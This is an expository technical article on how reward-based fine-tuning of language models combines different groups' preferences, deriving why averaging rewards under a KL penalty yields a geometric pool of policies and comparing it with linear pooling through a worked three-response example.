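# Geometric and other pooling rules for combining preferences in reward-based fine-tuning

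## How human preferences reach a fine-tuned model

A pooling rule combines several probability distributions into one. Statisticians developed such rules to merge the forecasts of experts who disagree. They matter for language models because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one from that distribution. After training a model on text, developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shift these probabilities towards responses that people like. People like different responses, but training combines their preferences into a single set of probabilities. The pooling rule determines whose preferred responses the model gives, and how often. Training applies such a rule even if the developer didn't deliberately choose one. A weighted geometric mean is one candidate. The main alternatives are the arithmetic mean, rules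 that use only comparisons between responses, and rules that protect whoever fares worst.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF was initially developed for tasks other than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained an agent to score highly on it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

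The InstructGPT recipe has three steps. First, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate those answers. Contractors then rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The developer splits each ranking into pairs and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which response in each pair the contractor ranked higher. Finally, the developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

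Raters compare because they are bad at giving marks. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people could not give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. To get from comparisons back to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response y has a score r(y), and that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability

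P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

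The model fixes the unit of reward but not the zero point. A gap of 1 between two scores always means odds of e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1) in favor of the higher-scoring response, but adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Developers therefore set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations average zero. Ziegler and colleagues also rescale the scores to a variance of one. Rescaling matters more when several reward models are added together, because it changes how much weight each one has in the total.

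The formula doesn't include which rater made each choice, so if all the labels go into one dataset, the fit treats disagreement between two people the same as inconsistency in one person. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are noisy readings of one common truth.

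Some of the disagreement is noise. When Ziegler and colleagues rated summaries and the sentiment of texts themselves, they picked the same best response out of four only about 60% of the time, though they shared an understanding of the task (guessing would give 25%). InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on labellers in the training set to 69.6% on those outside it. One would expect a larger drop if the groups had wanted very different things. But the groups came from a team of about 40 people, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers had selected these people partly for agreeing with them, so the test doesn't show how a wider public would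 divide.

### Training against the reward

A policy, written π, is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy π_ref is the model as it stood before the reinforcement learning step. If the developer simply maximised the reward, the policy would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective charges for distance from the reference. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

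KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response is under the new policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It grows large when the new policy favours responses that the reference almost never gives, and it is infinite if the reference never gives some of them. Swapping the two policies generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

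Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the expected reward less β times the divergence. A large β keeps the model close to its reference, and a small one lets it chase the reward. (Halpern and colleagues put 1/β where β stands here, so in their formulas a large β means a weak penalty.) The objective has an exact solution, the reference policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward. Practical algorithms only approximate it.

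Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy within the range of text on which the reward model was trained. In their style tasks, raters judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In their experiments, runs that moved further from the reference earned more reward but produced less natural text.

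Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert reports that developers now use either a small fixed β or, in many recipes that reward verifiably correct answers, no KL term. The GLM-5 team removed the term to speed up learning, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 train without a reference policy. Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. Results that depend on the penalty therefore apply better to training on human preferences than to the newest recipes for tool-using agents.

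### Where the combining happens

Suppose two groups of raters want different things. A developer can bring their preferences together at four points.

Preferences can first be combined in the labels. If several people judge the same pair of responses, the developer can keep a single verdict. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments take the majority vote, which gives a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split the same label. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) estimates each rater's accuracy and looks for clusters of like-minded raters before choosing a label. For InstructGPT, a single contractor judged most comparisons to save money, so there was little to vote on. The developers pooled the labels, and fitting the reward model combined them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) calls this a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".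 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same complaint in terms of welfare, arguing that when the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy optimises an implicit rule and not society's preferences. Under ideal conditions, that rule ranks responses by their Borda scores, which measure how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative.

The developer can instead fit a separate reward model for each group and combine the rewards, most simply as a weighted average. The weights are then explicit, so people can see and dispute them. Fitting separate models requires knowing who gave which label, but *Crowd-PrefRL* points out that the public datasets for studying diverse preferences leave out annotator identifiers.

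A third possibility is to give each group its own policy and combine the policies' output probabilities. In *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, Vojnović (2026) studies a setting where this happens without anyone planning it. Ordinary RLHF reconciles preferences once, before it optimises the policy. But when institutions cannot share their raw data, or when several models keep adjusting to one another's behaviour, reconciliation continues throughout training. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and mixing two models' probabilities at every token gives a different distribution from mixing their probabilities for whole responses. The rules below apply to whole responses.

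The last place to combine preferences is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One can fine-tune a copy of the model for each group and then average the copies' weights. This takes little compute, but a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the averaged model need not correspond to any recognisable average of the copies' policies. If the copies differ only in their final linear layer, however, averaging the weights averages the log-probabilities of each next token, up to a constant, and so yields a geometric mean of the copies' distributions at every token.

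The same rule can apply at more than one of these points. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, compare a method that aggregates individual reward models with one in which each labeller states a probability for every candidate answer and the developer aggregates the probabilities. They prove that the two methods are equivalent if labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among more than two options. We therefore need to know what formula a developer uses to combine preferences, as well as where the developer combines them.

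### Raters, tasks and reward sources

The same formulas apply whether the index i numbers groups of raters, tasks such as coding and summarising, or sources of reward, such as one model that scores helpfulness, another that scores safety and a program that checks the format. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that training on human preferences and training on verifiable correctness share one objective and differ only in where r comes from. Sources can conflict just as people do, and the priority given to each can change. For potentially harmful requests to InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

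Weighting people differs ethically from weighting scoring programs. A developer may give a format checker a weight of 0.02 simply because the model then works well, since the checker loses nothing if the model ignores it. Giving the same weight to a fifth of the raters would have to be justified to them, because people, unlike scoring programs, can have a claim to be represented. (A safety reward may stand in for people whom a harmful answer would hurt, in which case the claim is theirs.) A claim to representation doesn't have to mean a weight equal to one's share of the population. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that for text that disproportionately affects a minority, one may want to count the labellers from that minority more heavily.

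### The linear and the geometric pool

Let π_1, …, π_n be the policies that fine-tuning would yield if it used only the reward of group 1, …, group n, and let w_1, …, w_n be weights that sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean,

π_lin(y) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y).

It has a simple physical meaning: draw a group at random according to the weights, then answer with that group's policy. The geometric pool, or logarithmic pool, multiplies where the linear pool adds:

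π_geo(y) = (1/Z) · Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i).

Here Z is the sum of the products over all responses. We divide by Z because geometric means of probabilities generally add up to less than one. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) makes this point about pooling people's beliefs. The geometric pool is a special case of a product of experts, whose exponents need not sum to one.

Take two policies over two responses, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), with equal weights:

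- Linear: (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 and (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.30.
- Geometric: √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25.

The second line is easier to follow using odds. The first policy has odds of 9 to 1, the second has odds of 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3.

### A running example

A small invented example is enough to compare the rules. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. For instance, A could be blunt, B gentle, and C frank but polite. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. Group 1, with 60% of the raters, prefers A, and group 2, with 40%, prefers B. C is a compromise that neither group ranks first and neither strongly dislikes.

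| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60%), policy if alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Group 1, reward | 4.38 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Group 2 (40%), policy if alone | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Group 2, reward | 0 | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The rewards can be calculated from the policies. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For group 1, A's reward is therefore log(0.80/0.01) = 4.38 higher than B's, and C's is log(0.19/0.01) = 2.94 higher than B's. Setting the reward of each group's worst response to zero is a convention, since adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its policy.

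Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards also determine how a member of group 1 would answer a comparison. She picks A over B about 99% of the time, C over B 95%, and A over C 81%. For a member of group 2, the percentages are the same with A and B exchanged.

Even when only group 1's preferences count, the policy does not always answer A, because of the divergence penalty. A policy that always answered A would get a reward of 4.38, but its divergence from the uniform reference is log 3 = 1.10, which leaves 3.28. The policy in the table has a lower average reward, 4.07, but its penalty is 0.56, which leaves a higher total of 3.51.

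## Why adding rewards multiplies policies

The policy in the table gives group 1 a total of 3.51, the most any policy can give it. Rearranging the training objective shows why and yields a formula for the best policy under any reward. That formula also shows what happens when a developer averages several rewards.

### The best policy for one reward

Written out as a sum over responses, the objective is

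J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Take −β outside the whole expression. The reward inside becomes −r(y)/β, and since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move into the denominator of the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This would be a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets summed to one. It doesn't, so call its sum Z and divide by it:

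π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Now π* is a proper policy. Putting Z·π* in place of the square brackets gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can change only the second term. That term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy, with a total of β log Z.

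We can check this with the running example. Group 1's exponentiated rewards are 80, 1 and 19, so with a uniform reference, Z is 100/3 and log Z is 3.51. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of log(1/0.80) = 0.22 from π*, and its total is 3.28, which is below log Z by about the same amount.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the formula in these steps. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with Lagrange multipliers and describes it as exponentially tilting the base policy by the reward. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and reinforcement learning and concludes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with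 KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence.

The formula is easier to use as odds. For any two responses,

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

Training multiplies the reference's odds by e for every β of difference in reward. Inverting the formula recovers reward differences from a policy and its reference, which is how the rewards in the running example came from the policies. *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced DPO, a method that uses this inversion to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

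### A product, but not yet a mean

In pooling terms, π* is a product of two experts, the reference with exponent 1 and the distribution proportional to exp(r) with exponent 1/β. The exponents add up to 1 + 1/β, which is more than 1, so π* is not a weighted geometric mean of the two.

When the experts are identical, their geometric mean is the same policy, but their product is sharper. Suppose the reference is already (0.80, 0.01, 0.19), the policy that group 1's reward yields from a uniform start. Training it again on the same reward with β = 1 squares each probability and then rescales, which gives (0.95, 0.00, 0.05).

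An entropy bonus removes this effect. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y), is largest when all responses are equally likely, and reinforcement learning algorithms often reward it to encourage exploration. Adding α·H(π) to the objective gives

Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − (α + β) log π(y) ].

The coefficient of log π(y) was β and is now α + β. Taking that coefficient outside and repeating the earlier steps gives

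π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp( r(y)/(α+β) )

= up to rescaling, π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · [exp( r(y)/α )]^(α/(α+β)).

The distribution proportional to exp(r/α) is the best policy with the entropy bonus and no reference. Because the exponents β/(α+β) and α/(α+β) now sum to one, the optimum is a true geometric mean of that policy and the reference, with more weight on whichever has the larger coefficient. If α = β = 1 and the reference is again (0.80, 0.01, 0.19), training on group 1's reward leaves the policy unchanged. From a uniform reference, the same settings give (0.63, 0.07, 0.30), which is flatter than the policy without the bonus.

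An entropy bonus acts as a second reference policy, which is uniform. Dymetman notes that with k possible responses, the KL divergence of π from the uniform policy is log k − H(π). Since log k is constant, rewarding entropy with weight α has the same effect as penalizing divergence from the uniform policy with weight α. The running example has a uniform reference, so its KL penalty is already an entropy bonus.

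In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the same family of policies by splitting the KL penalty into an entropy term and a cross-entropy term, each with its own coefficient. (Their α is the α + β used here.) They note that the usual bonuses in reinforcement learning are orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they consider. An ordinary bonus would therefore usually leave the exponent on the reference close to 1.

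### Averaging the rewards of several groups

Now suppose that each group has its own reward r_i, and that the developer trains on the average r = Σ_i w_i r_i, with weights that sum to one. There is no entropy bonus. Because the weights sum to one, π_ref is the product of its own powers π_ref^(w_i), so each group's factor can take a share of it:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( Σ_i w_i r_i(y) / β )

= Π_i [ π_ref(y) exp( r_i(y)/β ) ]^(w_i)

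∝ Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i).

Each square bracket is group i's own best policy, apart from a constant that cancels in the rescaling. Training once on the averaged reward therefore gives exactly the geometric pool of the policies from training on each group's reward separately. This happens because rewards appear in exponents, so adding rewards multiplies the exponential terms. The reference still has a total exponent of 1, but it is now part of the group policies. The same π* can therefore be written as a plain product of the reference and the exponential reward terms, or as a weighted geometric mean of the group policies.

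Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, credit this identity to Shi and colleagues (2024), who used it to handle any mix of objectives by combining models already trained on one objective each. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, reach the same rule by starting from policies rather than rewards. They treat the logarithm of each agent's probability for an outcome as that agent's utility, add the weighted utilities and convert the sum back into probabilities.

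For the running example, the average rewards are 0.6 × 4.38 = 2.63 for A, 0.4 × 4.38 = 1.75 for B, and 2.94 for C. Their exponentials are 13.9, 5.8 and 19.0, which rescale to probabilities of about (0.36, 0.15, 0.49). Raising each group's policy to the power of its weight and multiplying gives the same probabilities. For A, the product is 0.80^0.6 × 0.01^0.4 = 0.139. For B it is 0.058, and for C it is 0.190, since both groups give C that probability. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.386, gives (0.36, 0.15, 0.49) again.

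Neither group alone would give C more than 19% of the time, yet the pooled policy gives it almost half the time. The increase comes entirely from the rescaling. Where the groups agree, the geometric mean keeps their common value, and where they disagree, it falls well below the arithmetic mean. So A and B lose most of their probability, while C loses none. Dividing by 0.386 then multiplies every value by 2.6, and C gains the most.

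### Lowering the penalty

Halving β doubles every exponent. The pool becomes (0.33, 0.06, 0.62), and further reductions push it towards C:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each group's own policy becomes less likely to choose the compromise, even though their pool becomes more likely to choose it. At β = 0.5, group 1's policy alone would choose A 95% of the time and C only 5%.

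By the odds formula, if two responses differ at all in average reward, the odds in favor of the higher one grow without bound as β goes to zero. All the probability therefore goes to the response with the highest average reward, and if several tie, they split it in the proportions the reference gave them. Here C has the highest average, with 2.94 against A's 2.63. In this limit, the groups' shares of the raters matter only because they determine which response comes first. If group 1 grew from 60% to just over 67% of the raters, A would overtake C and get all the probability.

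We have to pool the policies before taking β to 0. At β = 0, group 1's policy always answers A and group 2's always answers B, so every response has zero probability under at least one of them. All the products are then zero, and the geometric pool doesn't exist. Korbak and colleagues object to training without a penalty even for a single reward, because the model collapses onto the highest-scoring text. They argue this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

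Repeated training has the same effect as a small β. If a developer trains against a fixed reward t times, each time using the latest policy as the new reference, the exponent grows to t·r/β. Vojnović proves a version of this for networks in which each agent uses the geometric mean of the policies it observes as its reference. The agents' log-odds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and all the agents settle on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards, if there is only one.

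According to Slocum and colleagues, β is commonly set between 0.01 and 0.1. This suggests that the values used in practice fall near the bottom of the table, although β is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

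### Weights that do not sum to one, and unequal penalties

Developers often just add rewards, which gives each a weight of 1. Let W be the sum of the weights. The product Π_i π_i^(w_i) then contains the reference to the power W, when it should appear only once. The correct formula removes the surplus:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−W) · Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i).

When two rewards are added, the combined policy is π_1·π_2/π_ref, normalized. Leaving out the division by π_ref can cause a large error. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and each reward scores them equally, training changes nothing. Both source policies and the correct combined policy are then (0.9, 0.1). Without the division, the normalized product is (0.99, 0.01), which looks like a strong preference even though neither reward favors either response.

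If the weights sum to W < 1, the reference acts as an extra group with weight 1 − W and no preference of its own. If W > 1, the reference has a negative exponent. In that case, dividing all the weights by W and replacing β with β/W gives the same policy as an ordinary geometric pool of sharper group policies. In the running example, weights of 1.2 and 0.8 have the same effect as weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with β halved.

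In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train one policy for each reward and a "negative" policy that learns what failure on any of the rewards looks like. The combined model multiplies powers of the reward policies and divides by a power of the negative policy. They require the sum of the reward policies' exponents minus the negative policy's exponent to equal 1, so that the reference appears exactly once and needs no correction.

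Unequal penalties also change the weights. Suppose a developer trains each group's policy with its own penalty β_i and then pools the policies with weights w_i that sum to one. The pool is

Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( Σ_i (w_i/β_i) r_i(y) ).

Group i's reward therefore has an effective weight of w_i/β_i. If β_1 stays at 1 in the running example but group 2's policy is trained with β_2 = 0.5, the effective weights become 0.6 and 0.8, and the pool becomes (0.13, 0.31, 0.57). B now ranks above A, although group 1's nominal weight is still 60%. Doubling the scale of group 2's rewards would have the same effect. To restore the intended weights under a common β, the developer would have to give each policy the exponent w_i·β_i/β and correct the power of the reference. In Vojnović's networks, each agent's weight takes the same form, with its long-run share of the network's attention divided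 by its β.

### Two ways of staying close to every group

The geometric pool also solves a problem that doesn't mention rewards. Given the group policies, find the single policy whose weighted average divergence from them is smallest:

minimise Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i).

By the definition of the pool, Σ_i w_i log π_i(y) = log π_geo(y) + log Z, where Z is now the sum by which the pool was rescaled (0.386 in the example). Substituting this gives

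Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i) = KL(π ‖ π_geo) − log Z.

Only the first term depends on π, and it is zero when π is the geometric pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) credits this characterisation to Abbas (2009). Vojnović uses it to show that penalising a model for its distance from several others is equivalent to penalising it for its distance from their geometric mean.

Swapping the two policies inside each divergence leads to the linear pool, because

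Σ_i w_i KL(π_i ‖ π) = KL(π_lin ‖ π) + Σ_i w_i KL(π_i ‖ π_lin),

and the last sum doesn't depend on π. The linear pool in the running example is (0.48, 0.33, 0.19), and each pool wins on its own measure:

| Weighted average divergence | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| from the pool to the groups, Σ w_i KL(π ‖ π_i) | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| from the groups to the pool, Σ w_i KL(π_i ‖ π) | 0.71 | 0.49 |

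The linear and geometric pools differ most when one group gives a response almost no probability. Suppose group 2's probability for A falls from 1% to 0.01% and B receives the difference. A's probability stays at 48% in the linear pool but drops from 36% to 8% in the geometric pool.

The sum KL(π ‖ π_2) contains the term π(A) log(π(A)/π_2(A)), which grows without limit as π_2(A) shrinks, so keeping it small requires giving A less probability. KL(π_2 ‖ π) instead contains π_2(A) log(π_2(A)/π(A)), which is almost zero when π_2(A) is tiny, whatever probability π gives A. This second direction heavily penalises giving almost no probability to a response that some group favours. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls the first direction "zero-forcing" and the second "zero-avoiding".

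Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare geometric pooling to a logical AND and linear pooling to a logical OR. They call the geometric pool pessimistic and "even dictatorial", because one member can remove a response by giving it zero probability, whatever probabilities the others give it. KL-penalised training can't produce such a zero from finite rewards, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. But it can come close. Halving β in the running example cuts group 2's own probability for A from 0.01 to 0.00015. A group's power to suppress a response thus depends on how far it scores that response below the alternatives, in units of β.

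### When the identity holds

The identity describes the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* allows any distribution over responses, but Korbak and colleagues point out that a given network may be unable to represent π*. In the rearranged objective, a policy π scores β·KL(π ‖ π*) below the optimum, so the shortfall is small when β is small. In the running example, always answering C loses 0.71 at β = 1 but only 0.004 at β = 0.1. Preserving the 4% that the formula gives to A therefore barely improves the objective at β = 0.1. How well a trained model matches the pool's smaller probabilities is an empirical question.

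The developer must also average the rewards themselves. Xiong and Singh note that the identity fails for non-linear combinations, such as taking the lowest of several rewards. It also generally fails when the developer pools the labels and fits a single reward model, because the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model is not linear. In the running example, the averaged rewards imply that A beats B in 71% of comparisons, but A wins only 60% in the pooled labels, because A can't win more than 100% of a group's comparisons, however strongly that group prefers it. A developer who mixes all the labels together, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, doesn't generally get the geometric pool of the groups' policies.

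All the group policies need the same reference policy. If they start from different ones, their geometric pool is still the optimum for the averaged reward, but the penalty measures distance from the geometric mean of the references. If any reference gives a response zero probability, the pooled policy does too.

The identity holds for whole responses but generally not token by token, because the amount of rescaling after each token depends on the tokens already written.

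## The case for geometric pooling

Averaging rewards and training with a KL penalty produces the geometric pool, whether or not it is a good way to combine preferences. Some defenders of the geometric pool appeal to Bayes' rule, and others point out that pooling before or after training gives the same result. Others argue that every group can gain from it, or that it protects a group from responses it detests.

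### The reference as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. KL-penalised training also multiplies the odds between two responses, but by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards instead of on evidence.

Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The best policy is then the posterior, and training is variational inference, which means searching a family of models for the one closest to a posterior that nobody can compute directly. In their view, the KL penalty makes the training target a posterior.

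Korbak and colleagues' blog post on their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, illustrates how a model collapses when trained on reward alone. In their example, a model was rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris". Countless sentences would have earned the full reward, and extra mentions earned nothing, yet the model came to mention Paris as often as it could. They also cite generative distributional control, which minimises a model's divergence from a target distribution instead of maximising a reward, and gets comparable results. They therefore credit the divergence term with the success of RLHF.

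Several readers of the blog post disagreed. One argued that the best action is not random, so a model should usually give the answer that looks best given its beliefs. If a developer wants ten different samples, the reward should include diversity, and staying close to web text is an odd way to get it. This reader valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and stops the policy from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Another called the penalty an optimisation hack and said anyone who values diversity should put it in the objective. A third noted that PPO, the usual training algorithm, already limits how far each update moves the policy, so a well-tuned run can do without the penalty.

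One reply was that if people never learn to give reliable feedback on a task as hard as telling the truth, staying close to existing text limits how far a model can exploit their mistakes. Another was that someone who wants a decision-maker may have only a practical use for the reference, but someone who wants a model of human knowledge has reason to value closeness to it for its own sake. Korbak and colleagues add that a full distribution is useful even when each prompt has one best answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor.

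These replies justify some penalty but don't establish its size. In the Bayesian reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. A detective would get that strength from the facts of the case, but nothing comparable fixes β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings.

The argument also supports geometric pooling less than it seems to, because it only explains why the best policy for a given reward has the form it has. When several groups have different rewards, Bayes' rule would multiply in each independent piece of evidence at full strength, giving each group a weight of 1. In the running example, that yields (0.15, 0.15, 0.69), regardless of the 60–40 split between the groups. The geometric pool instead raises each group's evidence to the power of its weight, as one would for witnesses who are repeating the same information. Franz Dietrich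 and Christian List, who have studied pooling rules through their axioms, argue that geometric pooling suits experts who share their information, while plain multiplication suits experts whose information is private. They think the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to find the truth.

Raters who want different things fit neither case, since they aren't witnesses to a common fact. Korbak and colleagues themselves say that disagreement among raters makes the idea of a ground truth for the reward model problematic. Their framework separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and choosing a pooling rule is part of choosing the target. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that RLHF is a special case of the strictly more general approach of matching a model to a target distribution. A developer could therefore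 accept the whole Bayesian account and still choose the linear pool as the target.

### Pooling before or after training

A more specific argument comes from statistics. Suppose a panel of experts must give a single probability distribution, and an experiment is about to produce data. The panel could pool its opinions now and update the result later, or each expert could update before the panel pools. Madansky called a pooling rule externally Bayesian if both orders give the same distribution (as reported in Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986, *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*).

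In fine-tuning, a reward that all groups share takes the place of the new data. Let s(y) be such a reward, for instance a safety score that every group accepts, and let L(y) = exp(s(y)/β). Training any policy on s, with that policy as the reference, multiplies it by L and rescales. If each group's policy goes through this training before pooling, the result is

Π_i [ π_i(y) L(y) ]^(w_i) = L(y)^(Σ_i w_i) · Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i)

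= L(y) · Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i), because the weights sum to one.

Pooling first and then training the pool on s also gives the last expression, apart from a constant that the rescaling removes.

The linear pool doesn't have this property. Suppose the safety score in the running example is zero for B and C and −2.3 for A, so that training on it multiplies A's probability by 0.1 before rescaling:

| | A | B | C |
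|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool, either order | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Linear pool, pooling first | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Linear pool, safety training first | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

With the linear pool, whether B or C is the most common response depends on whether the developer pools before or after safety training. Safety training removes probability mostly from group 1's policy, because A is group 1's favourite. Before rescaling, group 1's policy keeps only 28% of its probability, while group 2's keeps 99%. If the developer pools first, group 1's share of the mixture therefore falls from 60% to 30%. If each group's policy goes through safety training first, each is rescaled separately, so group 1 keeps its 60%.

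Group 1 shouldn't lose half its representation because a safety rule applies to its favourite answer. A Bayesian would welcome the shift in weights if the groups were rival hypotheses and the safety score were evidence for one over the other. Linear pooling can avoid the shift if pooling is always the last step. That works when one developer controls every stage, but it is harder when separate institutions train the policies and someone else adds a safety stage after the merge.

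Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that the geometric pool is the only rule with this property under certain regularity conditions. The later paper by Genest and colleagues characterises all externally Bayesian rules and gives conditions under which the group's opinion is proportional to the geometric average. Some such conditions are needed. For example, a rule that takes the geometric pool, halves the probability of every response longer than 500 words and rescales is also externally Bayesian, because the same factor of one half applies whether updating comes before or after pooling. Requiring unanimous groups to keep their common policy would exclude this rule.

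The geometric pool's independence of order carries over to fine-tuning as a practical convenience, because the proof above relies only on the fact that training multiplies a policy by a common factor. The claim that rationality requires this independence doesn't carry over, because the axiom is about beliefs rather than preferences. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), a survey of this literature, mainly addresses how to form a consensus among experts about an unknown quantity, whereas the fine-tuned policies of two groups aren't estimates of anything.

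### Counting paraphrases

The geometric pool has its own inconsistency, because its result can depend on what counts as one response. Suppose C, the frank but polite answer, comes in two wordings that mean the same thing. Each group still gives C 19% of the time in total, but group 1 gives the first wording 18% of the time and the second 1%, and group 2 does the reverse.

| | A | B | C, both wordings |
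|---|---|---|---|
| Treating C as one response | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Treating C as two wordings | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

A now comes first, although neither group has changed how often it gives A, B or C. Each wording of C has a low probability in one of the groups, so multiplying the groups' probabilities lowers both wordings. The linear pool gives C 19% either way, because adding the wordings' probabilities before averaging gives the same result as adding them afterwards.

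The geometric pool is unaffected when the groups agree on how to divide C between the wordings. If both groups use the first wording a fraction f of the time, then f and 1 − f factor out of the products, and the two parts add up to the original value. A defender can therefore argue that the pool reacts only to differences the groups care about, since if group 1 strongly dislikes the second wording, the two wordings are different responses for that group.

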